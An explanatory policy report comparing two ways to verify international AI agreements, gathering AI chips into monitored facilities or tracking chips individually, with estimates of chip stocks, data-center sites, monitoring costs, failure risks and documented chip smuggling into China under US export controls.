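# Gathering AI chips into a few monitored facilities or tracking them wherever they are

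## The two strategies and the chips they apply to

AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run advanced AI models. A government that wants to limit what others do with such models, or to check that a rival is keeping a promise about them, can try to control the chips in two broad ways. Under *consolidation*, governments move AI chips into a limited number of declared facilities, which are data centers they report to a monitoring body and open to its inspectors. They can also bring large existing facilities under the same monitoring. Under *chip tracking*, the chips stay where their owners put them, and the monitoring body keeps track of individual chips through records, inspections or signals from the hardware.

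No government has tried either strategy in full, and the closest examples are proposals. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, a bill on checking the location of exported chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty between the United States and China that relies on gathering chips into monitored facilities.

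### Chips, clusters and the units of computing

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that measures trends in AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022.

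Gaming graphics cards do similar arithmetic to AI chips, so any rule about AI chips has to define which chips it covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that US export controls have used total performance, performance density and whether the seller markets the chip for data centers. The draft treaty's notes suggest that inspectors could recognize current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, though designs will change. Scher and Thiergart worry that somebody could pool gaming cards, as cryptocurrency miners have done, and that a monitor would then have to inspect private homes. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large pool.

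The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a job, such as training a model, is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or a whole facility is its FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An inspector can calculate a facility's speed from an inventory of its hardware, but calculating a training run's total FLOP requires knowing what the chips did for weeks or months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Four prohibit training runs above a fixed total, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and two of those four also prohibit computing above a fixed speed.

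Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a single chip at that speed would need about 16,000 years. A hundred thousand of them would need about two months, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Developers therefore network thousands of chips into a *cluster*, a set that can work on one task. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training compute comes from using more chips, and the rest from longer runs and faster chips.

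A cluster can be spread across several buildings. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centers, and Scher and Thiergart consider a state that splits a run needing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. They think a state determined to cheat would accept the extra cost even if the split made the run 30 percent more expensive.

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. A rule against large training runs would therefore apply to big clusters, while a rule against *using* a dangerous model would have to cover clusters as small as roughly a single server. As training methods improve, rules on training would also have to cover smaller clusters. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting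 AI development, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at the low end, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in *H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. A treaty that limits computing capacity would be concerned with H100-equivalents, but the people who tag and check chips need the number of physical chips, which can be quite different.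 In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts at 2 million H100-equivalents.

### What each strategy should catch

Chip tracking grew out of export control. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the problem for enforcement is *diversion*, the movement of a legally sold chip to a forbidden buyer or country. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the usual route in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). A legitimate shipment goes to an approved buyer, then passes through a complicated series of transactions to a prohibited user. CNAS wrote that exporters and officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip once it had left the country.

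The simplest remedy is a register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one that gives each advanced chip a unique identifier and tracks it from fabrication to destruction, and compares this chain of custody to the accounting of nuclear material. Owners can give a register false information, so many proposals add *location verification*, meaning any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. An *on-chip mechanism* could go further by using hardware or firmware on or beside the chip to report on its use or limit it. CNAS gives the example of a chip that slows down or stops once its owner has used up a licence for a set amount of work.

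Consolidation comes from work on treaties and is meant to catch forbidden training runs and other breaches by the parties themselves. Under the regime Barnett outlines, states prohibit training above a compute threshold and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers. Monitoring hardware there checks that the chips aren't used for forbidden training, and close tracking of chip production ensures that new chips go only to those data centers. One advantage of requiring every large cluster to be in a declared facility is that an undeclared cluster is itself a violation, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove what it was used for.

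The two strategies also differ in whose consent they need. An exporting country can make tracking a condition of sale, but it needs another state's permission to put inspectors in that state's data centers.

### Endpoints and attack surface

An *endpoint* is one thing the monitoring body must check, and the *attack surface* is the set of all points where someone could defeat the monitoring. Suppose a company owns 8,000 AI chips. If it keeps them in one declared building, the monitor has one endpoint, and the attack surface consists of the doors, the loading dock, the network cables, the cameras and the inspectors, who might be bribed. If the company spreads the chips over 200 offices and each chip reports its own location, the monitor has 8,000 endpoints. The attack surface now includes every chip's firmware, every connection between a chip and the monitor, and every chip's private key, the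 secret number it uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart regard the key as the main weak point, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

Having fewer endpoints is not always safer. Suppose cheats defeat one endpoint in a thousand. A monitor that tracks 8,000 chips separately would lose about eight of them. If all 8,000 were in a single building, the monitor would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them all, so the average loss would be the same.

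The case for fewer endpoints has to rest on two other arguments. First, a monitor with only one building to watch can station guards and resident inspectors there and check it daily, which it could not do at 200 offices, so the failure rate per endpoint should be much lower. Second, failures among tracked chips may not be independent. If an attacker finds a way to extract the key from one chip, the same method may well work on every chip of that model.

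### Why governments can control chips at all

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* bases its case for computing hardware as the point of control on the fact that chips are harder to copy than data and algorithms. Frontier AI needs large amounts of hardware, which is bulky enough to detect. A government can count chips and keep them from a buyer. The board's remaining argument is that few companies have the computing power to develop frontier AI, and that one company makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

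That company is TSMC, in Taiwan. An AI chip has a logic die that does the arithmetic and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data, joined by an advanced packaging process that TSMC calls CoWoS. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for advanced logic, by Epoch AI's estimate, and about 90 percent of the packaging. Its share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Three firms make nearly all HBM. In the same quarter SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market and Samsung 33 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in SamMobile (2026), which leaves most of the rest to Micron. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

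Each of these stages is a *chokepoint*, which all chips must pass through and few parties control. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Leading share | Index |
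|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is 1.2 for packaging and seven for cloud computing, and the cloud figure leaves out every buyer who runs chips on their own premises. So the further a chip travels from the factory, the more parties a monitor has to deal with.

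AI chips are easier to count at the packaging stage than at the logic stage. Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most advanced logic goes into phones and other products, so an inspector at a logic plant would have to pick AI chips out of a much larger flow, while one at a CoWoS packaging line would see almost only AI chips.

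China is the main exception. Huawei makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and they were roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. China also makes DRAM, the memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, the Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the DRAM market from 4 to 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That falls well short of a competitive HBM business, but it means that a monitoring scheme built on TSMC, ASML and the three HBM firms would need China's cooperation to cover China's own output. A secret factory is less of a concern, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant capable of making frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build covertly.

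Chokepoints also offer no control over chips that have already left the factory. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already distributed.

### Where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether others exist

A monitor may want to know where a given chip is, what its users are doing with it, or whether there are chips the monitor doesn't know about. These questions need different evidence, but discussions of chip control often treat them as one.

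Chip tracking mainly shows where chips are. Good location data would expose a server that was moved from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese developer who rents the same server over the internet while it stays in Malaysia, a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. A tracking scheme can monitor how chips are used only if it adds on-chip mechanisms, and those have to withstand an owner who has physical possession of the chip and unlimited time. CNAS concedes that the commercial versions of such mechanisms need considerable hardening before they could resist a well-resourced attacker.

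Consolidation works best for monitoring how chips are used. Inspectors in a declared facility can count the chips, then check their use with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of jobs that the operator has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if doubt remains, the operator can cut the power to every chip in the building from a single point. Nobody can do the equivalent for chips spread across 200 offices without trusting the chips themselves.

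Neither strategy finds unknown chips by itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out work in small secret data centers. Tracking helps indirectly, because a monitor with good production records can subtract the chips it has accounted for from the total made, which gives the maximum number that could be hidden. Tracking also keeps that number from growing, provided that it starts at the factory. But finding chips that dropped out of the records years ago requires a search using satellites, electricity data, informants and spies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as smaller clusters become dangerous, this search will fail before the other parts of a control regime do.

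In practice the strategies overlap, because nobody can gather chips without first locating them. Barnett's regime first locates chips, then consolidates them, then monitors them. Scher and Thiergart argue in an appendix that monitors should track chips rather than data centers, because most data centers contain no AI chips and one training run can be spread across several small sites. They also advise governments to start centralizing chips early, for example with tax incentives for universities and start-ups that place their chips in large data centers, since a later agreement would then depend on fewer operators and governments.

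Much of the gathering has already happened for commercial reasons. According to Barnett, the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centers, so consolidation would largely mean sending inspectors to existing buildings. The chips scattered elsewhere are harder to consolidate, and Barnett would keep their number from growing by limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them remote access to chips in the large centers instead.

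## How many chips and sites there are to watch

Barnett is probably right that a few large data centers hold most AI chips, but the public evidence is weakest on where the chips are. Estimates of how many chips companies have bought are decent, and estimates of who owns them are rougher. The best public list of sites covers less than half of the world's AI computing power.

### Counting the chips

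Chip designers don't publish full sales figures, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from revenue. For Nvidia, it starts with the company's reported revenue from data-center computing, which was $111 billion in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year. It splits that among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each share by the model's price. It checks the results against some shipment totals that Nvidia has disclosed. Amazon's chips are harder to estimate because Epoch AI has to use indirect evidence, plus a minimum based on the size of Amazon's known data centers. Epoch AI warns that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

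By this method, designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten report 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", but this is almost certainly a count of H100-equivalents, not physical chips. They attribute 1.12 million of the total to China, which is close to the 1.1 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales table for Huawei's Ascend chips and the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Those sales come to about 3.0 million physical chips.

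The mix-up matters little for the world total. The rows of the same table sum to about 20.7 million physical chips and 18.1 million H100-equivalents, with part of the last quarter of 2025 missing. The two totals are close because old, slow chips happen to roughly offset new, fast ones.

The number of chips in any one group is not a reliable guide to the group's computing power. Google made about 2.4 million of a small chip called the TPU v5e, and Nvidia made about 2.5 million Blackwells. Tagging either group would take about the same amount of work, but the Blackwells have almost 14 times the computing power. China has roughly one in seven of the world's physical AI chips but only one in eighteen when computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, so tracking chips there would take much more work than its share of computing power suggests.

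Epoch AI reports that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 12.6 million H100-equivalents that the sales table gives for mid-2025 would have grown to about 33 million by mid-2026. The number of physical chips grows more slowly, because each generation is faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent in units but doubled in computing power.

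This growth helps a monitor that can track only new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a register started today that listed only new chips would cover 60 percent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84 percent after two. But there are easily enough older chips, which the register would miss, for a secret project.

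Many of the chips sold are also not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The other 4 to 8 million were between the designer and a working data center, for example at a server assembler. Inspectors stationed in declared facilities would not see these chips, so even a scheme that gathers chips into a few facilities has to track them during delivery.

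### Owners and sites

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

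Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents as traced to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are the Chinese share and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that further work could trace most of these chips and leave about a million with no known owner. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

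That bound is imprecise, because a 5 percent error in the world total would be a million H100-equivalents, about the capacity of the data center in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle houses chips for OpenAI. Public estimates based on revenue can't serve as an inventory. A government that could read the chip designers' order books would have a much more accurate estimate.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had placed about 15 percent of the world's AI chips in identified facilities, but that figure is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its catalog covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power, at 86 sites, by September 2026. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI searches for large sites using company announcements, news reports, satellite images and permits, and it hasn't covered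 all the large sites.

The catalog has since grown to 99 sites. The smallest draw under 50 megawatts (MW). SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which draws 1,246 MW and holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. Together the five largest sites hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In August 2024 the largest site held 80,000, and Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since.

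So Barnett's claim holds for the part of the world that anyone has mapped, and concentrated ownership suggests that much of the rest is similar.

### Are there millions of sites?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Compute at Scale* (2023) by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, with 70 percent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A site full of H100s needs about 1 MW per thousand chips, so these thresholds correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. Pilz and Heim thought their count of data centers above 10 MW was probably too low, because they were missing some corporate and Chinese facilities.

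These ranges cover all data centers, including the many that contain no AI chips, so they overstate the number of AI sites. But they predate most of the AI building boom, which must have increased the number of sites larger than 10 MW. A 10 MW site is also no longer large for AI, since the 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalog average about 160 MW. Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity, and Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

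The number of existing chips also limits how many clusters, and therefore sites, there could be. The table divides 20.2 million H100-equivalents into clusters of equal size. The last column divides only the 29 percent that the five big American companies don't own, assuming those companies keep theirs in large data centers.

| H100-equivalents per cluster | Most clusters possible, all owners | Most clusters possible, without the big five |
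|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,020 | 590 |
| 1,000 | 20,200 | 5,900 |
| 100 | 202,000 | 59,000 |
| 16 | 1.3 million | 370,000 |
| 8 (one typical server) | 2.5 million | 730,000 |
| 1 | 20.2 million | 5.9 million |

The draft US–China treaty would start monitoring clusters at 16 H100s. Even at that size, the chips outside the big five could fill at most 370,000 sites, and the real number must be far lower because many of those chips are in large clusters. They could fill two million sites only if each site held about three H100-equivalents. Using the 2026 stock would raise all of these figures by roughly 60 percent but would not change the conclusion that there are not millions of sites at any cluster size the proposed treaties cover. A fair guess is tens of thousands of sites if the rules reach down to 100 H100-equivalents, and hundreds to a couple of thousand if they stop at 10,000.

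Covering gaming cards would greatly increase the number of places to watch. Epoch AI's count includes only dedicated AI chips from five designers, and Koopmanschap and Barten also leave gaming cards out of scope. If, for illustration, 50 million households each owned one card powerful enough for a rule to cover, the number of places to watch would rise from tens of thousands to 50 million. Whether a treaty needs to cover gaming cards depends on training methods. Koopmanschap and Barten note that progress in training over slow connections would let developers use consumer cards and scattered hardware for work that now needs a cluster.

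The number of sites is also in the millions if a monitor has to search for hidden chips. A cluster of 100 H100s uses about as much electricity as a mid-size commercial customer, so somebody could hide one among the millions of such customers. A monitor that already knows where its chips are doesn't have to visit all these sites.

### What a budget buys

Suppose the monitoring body has $1 billion a year, and each month one endpoint in a thousand gives a false alarm, meaning it appears to be in violation when it isn't. These two figures, and the 500 facilities and 50 million households in the table, are invented to show how the number of endpoints affects enforcement.

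| What the monitor watches | Endpoints | Money per endpoint per year | False alarms per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large declared facilities | 500 | $2 million | 0.5 |
| Every data center above about 0.1 MW | 20,000 | $50,000 | 20 |
| Every AI chip | 20.2 million | about $50 | about 20,000 |
| Every household with a gaming card | 50 million | $20 | 50,000 |

If an inspector costs $200,000 a year, $2 million pays for ten at each facility, enough to keep somebody on site day and night. A budget of $50,000 pays for a quarter of an inspector's time, so perhaps a few visits a year, and $50 pays for half an hour.

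False alarms widen the gap. If each alarm costs $5,000 to investigate, the six a year from 500 facilities would cost $30,000, while the more than 240,000 a year from tracking every chip would cost $1.2 billion, which is more than the whole budget. Even if smugglers moved a hundred chips every month and the system caught all of them, only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

Dividing the budget by the number of endpoints makes sense for guards and inspectors, but not for automated checks, because software can query each additional chip at very little cost. If a tracking system cost $30 million a year to run plus $1 per chip, it would cover all 20.2 million chips for about $50 million, and the monitor could spend the other $950 million on people.

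A monitor can also cut the number of false alarms by repeating a check before sending anyone. If the second check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false result, and its errors are independent of the first check's, the 20,000 monthly alarms fall to about 20. The errors may not be independent, because a chip behind a permanently slow network connection may fail a location test based on signal delay every time.

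Chips are also housed in groups. A facility with 100,000 tracked chips would produce about 100 false alarms a month, and one inspector could resolve all of them in one visit. For chips at the sites already in Epoch AI's catalog, inspectors would visit the same buildings under either tracking or consolidation.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept that monitoring gets more expensive as rules cover smaller clusters, because more parties can then break the rules. For chips the monitor already knows about, though, they regard this as a matter of cost.

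### How failures add up

If every endpoint, whether a tracked chip or a facility, is equally likely to fail, both strategies lose the same number of chips on average, but the size of each loss differs greatly. Suppose 20.2 million chips are either tracked one by one or placed in 500 facilities of 40,400 each, and every endpoint has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The average loss is 20,200 chips a year either way, but each failure loses one chip under individual tracking and 40,400 when the chips are in facilities.

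If tracked chips fail independently, the monitor loses about 20,200 chips a year, and the number is within a few hundred of that almost every year. With 500 facilities, it loses none in 61 percent of years, one facility with 40,400 chips in 30 percent, and two or more facilities in the remaining 9 percent.

Which of these is worse depends on what a cheater can do with the lost chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training. A captured facility comes with power, cooling and a network, and if its chips are H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, it would reach that limit in about 17 hours. A server with eight stolen H100s would need about ten years. Scattered losses are therefore much less dangerous unless somebody collects the chips in one place, as smugglers can.

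Real facilities also differ in computing power. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days. A monitor should accept a lower chance of failure there than at a site with a few thousand chips.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the tracking case, since one method of attack may work on every chip of a model. Suppose that each of *N* chips fails with probability *p*, and that *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two chips, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number lost, a standard measure of how much it swings from year to year, is

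*N p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*N* − 1) *ρ*].

For the same chips in *M* equal facilities that fail independently, the variance is *N*² *p* (1 − *p*) / *M*. The two variances are equal when *ρ* is about 1/*M*, so with 500 facilities, a correlation of only 0.002 makes tracking as variable as the facilities. That correlation could come from a two-in-a-million yearly chance that somebody finds a flaw exposing every chip, and no engineer could honestly promise a chance that low.

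Variety in hardware somewhat limits the damage a single flaw can do. A flaw confined to Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200 would expose about 4.3 million chips in Epoch AI's table, or a fifth of the total. That is still more than a hundred times as many chips as the monitor would lose if it lost one of the 500 facilities.

Facilities can fail together too, since they may all use the same model of camera or the same software for reading power meters. A more serious risk is that a government that decides to leave an agreement can expel the inspectors from every site on its territory on the same day. Having 500 facilities instead of five offers no more protection against this, because the protection depends on how many governments would have to defect. Epoch AI reports that customs records suggest 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10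 percent in China. Everyone would at least notice an expulsion immediately, while a stolen key might stay secret for years.

The number of endpoints is not enough to decide between gathering chips and tracking them. A monitor also has to know how much it can spend on each endpoint, how likely endpoints are to fail together, how much computing power is at stake at each, and who physically holds the chips. Possession matters because an owner alone with a tracked chip has far more chances to defeat the monitoring than one with inspectors in the room.

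The ownership figures identify that holder only approximately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits chips to the cloud company that owns them even when an AI developer uses them, and some data centers are partly owned by outside investors. Anthropic, for instance, rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI. An inspector would need access from the building's operator to count the chips there, even if Anthropic had agreed to the count.

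## Chip smuggling under US export controls, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China while selling them to most of the rest of the world. This is the largest real test of controlling chips that are spread over many buyers, but it tests a weak form of control. The government relied on licences, exporters' checks of their customers, and investigations afterwards. It did not routinely track chips after delivery or require buyers to keep them in declared facilities. US authorities did secretly put location trackers in selected shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

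### What the controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the requirement also covers firms in other countries if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and it applies to resale as well as the first export. A Malaysian reseller who passes servers to a Chinese company's local subsidiary without a licence therefore breaks US law, even if the servers never leave Malaysia. Selling the same servers inside China is legal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out.

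The list of forbidden chips has changed several times. BIS tightened it in October 2023. In April 2025 it added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it reversed that decision in July. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), under the licence conditions shipments to China may not exceed half of comparable US shipments, and buyers may not resell the chips or give unauthorized outsiders remote access. Some researchers estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s on these terms. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit compliance once the chips are in China.

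Many chips change hands several times before they reach a user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the chain. A designer such as Nvidia may sell to a server manufacturer, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to the user. Chips can be diverted at each sale. If 1 percent of sales led to diversion, a chip sold four times would have about a 4 percent chance of being diverted. Most of this trade happens outside the United States, where American investigators have trouble detecting diversion or intervening.

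### How many chips got through

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. It most likely comes from Epoch AI, whose median for those two years is 466,000 chips. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a nearly identical number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) is the source of the earlier figure of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The table gives the medians, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

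| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS extrapolated from known cases by simulating two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large quantities from server makers or chip designers and passing on a portion. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

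Epoch AI estimated the same flow from both ends. At the export end, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then guessed what share of all smuggling is discovered. Its median guess is 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10 to 80 percent. Dividing the full 282,000 by 25 percent would give about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median for this method is 530,000 because it discounts allegations that may be false or overstated and chips that may not have reached China.

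Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from sales in China, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This method gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years. The figure of 660,000 combines the results of both methods.

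The three estimates agree more closely than their evidence justifies. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from the CNAS model. Some of the same chips probably appear at both ends of Epoch AI's calculation.

Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the average price implied by the largest criminal case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. The gap is about the size we would expect if Malaysia were a major smuggling route and the rest of the chips went through other countries, but it doesn't prove that the servers held forbidden chips.

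By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of its range, they would make up more than half of China's. Export controls can therefore fail at their main purpose even if they keep 97 percent of chips where they belong, if the other 3 percent all go to the buyer they are meant to exclude.

The 3 percent figure also doesn't measure how well chip tracking or consolidation would work, because smugglers faced no routine location checks and buyers could put their chips in any building. Some of the smuggling was a response to policy. The Financial Times reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban had closed the main legal route. The controls did make chips more expensive in China, where Epoch AI notes that chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the server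 maker's price.

### The documented cases

In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against people connected with Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, one of Nvidia's Blackwell models. In the indictment, prosecutors trace $510 million of servers to China in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI reads other passages to mean that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion total reached China. The allegations have not been tested in court.

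Prosecutors also allege that the front company had nowhere to store or use most of the servers it ordered. If so, an inspector who asked to see its data center would have had good reason to stop the sales, even without any signal from the chips. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public. Investigators can often reconstruct a repeat offender's earlier shipments, but by then the chips are already in China.

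The second-largest case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's inspections of its sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. The gap came to light because somebody compared a sales record with a physical count, as an inspector in a declared facility would.

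A single inspection isn't always enough to stop smuggling. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s because the order was so large. Epoch AI still includes the order in its list of smuggling cases, which excludes attempts known to have failed.

Together the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, or 83 percent. If the undetected cases are similar, a monitor could have stopped most of the diversion by closely watching a few large buyers. But the undetected cases may be smaller, because a scheme worth billions of dollars is easier to notice than one worth a few thousand. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 sellers inside China in 2024, many offering only dozens or hundreds of chips.

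Smaller flows appear in work by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks using public records. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, mapped three routes:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry.
- Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
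- Megaspeed, with $4.6 billion of imports, has a complicated ownership structure whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The first two routes add up to about $15 million, less than 1 percent of the alleged Supermicro total. Kondi counted only chips named explicitly in the available documents and thinks the findings almost certainly understate the trade, so they are better evidence of the routes used than of the number of chips smuggled.

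### Nvidia's account

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgment of smuggling into China.

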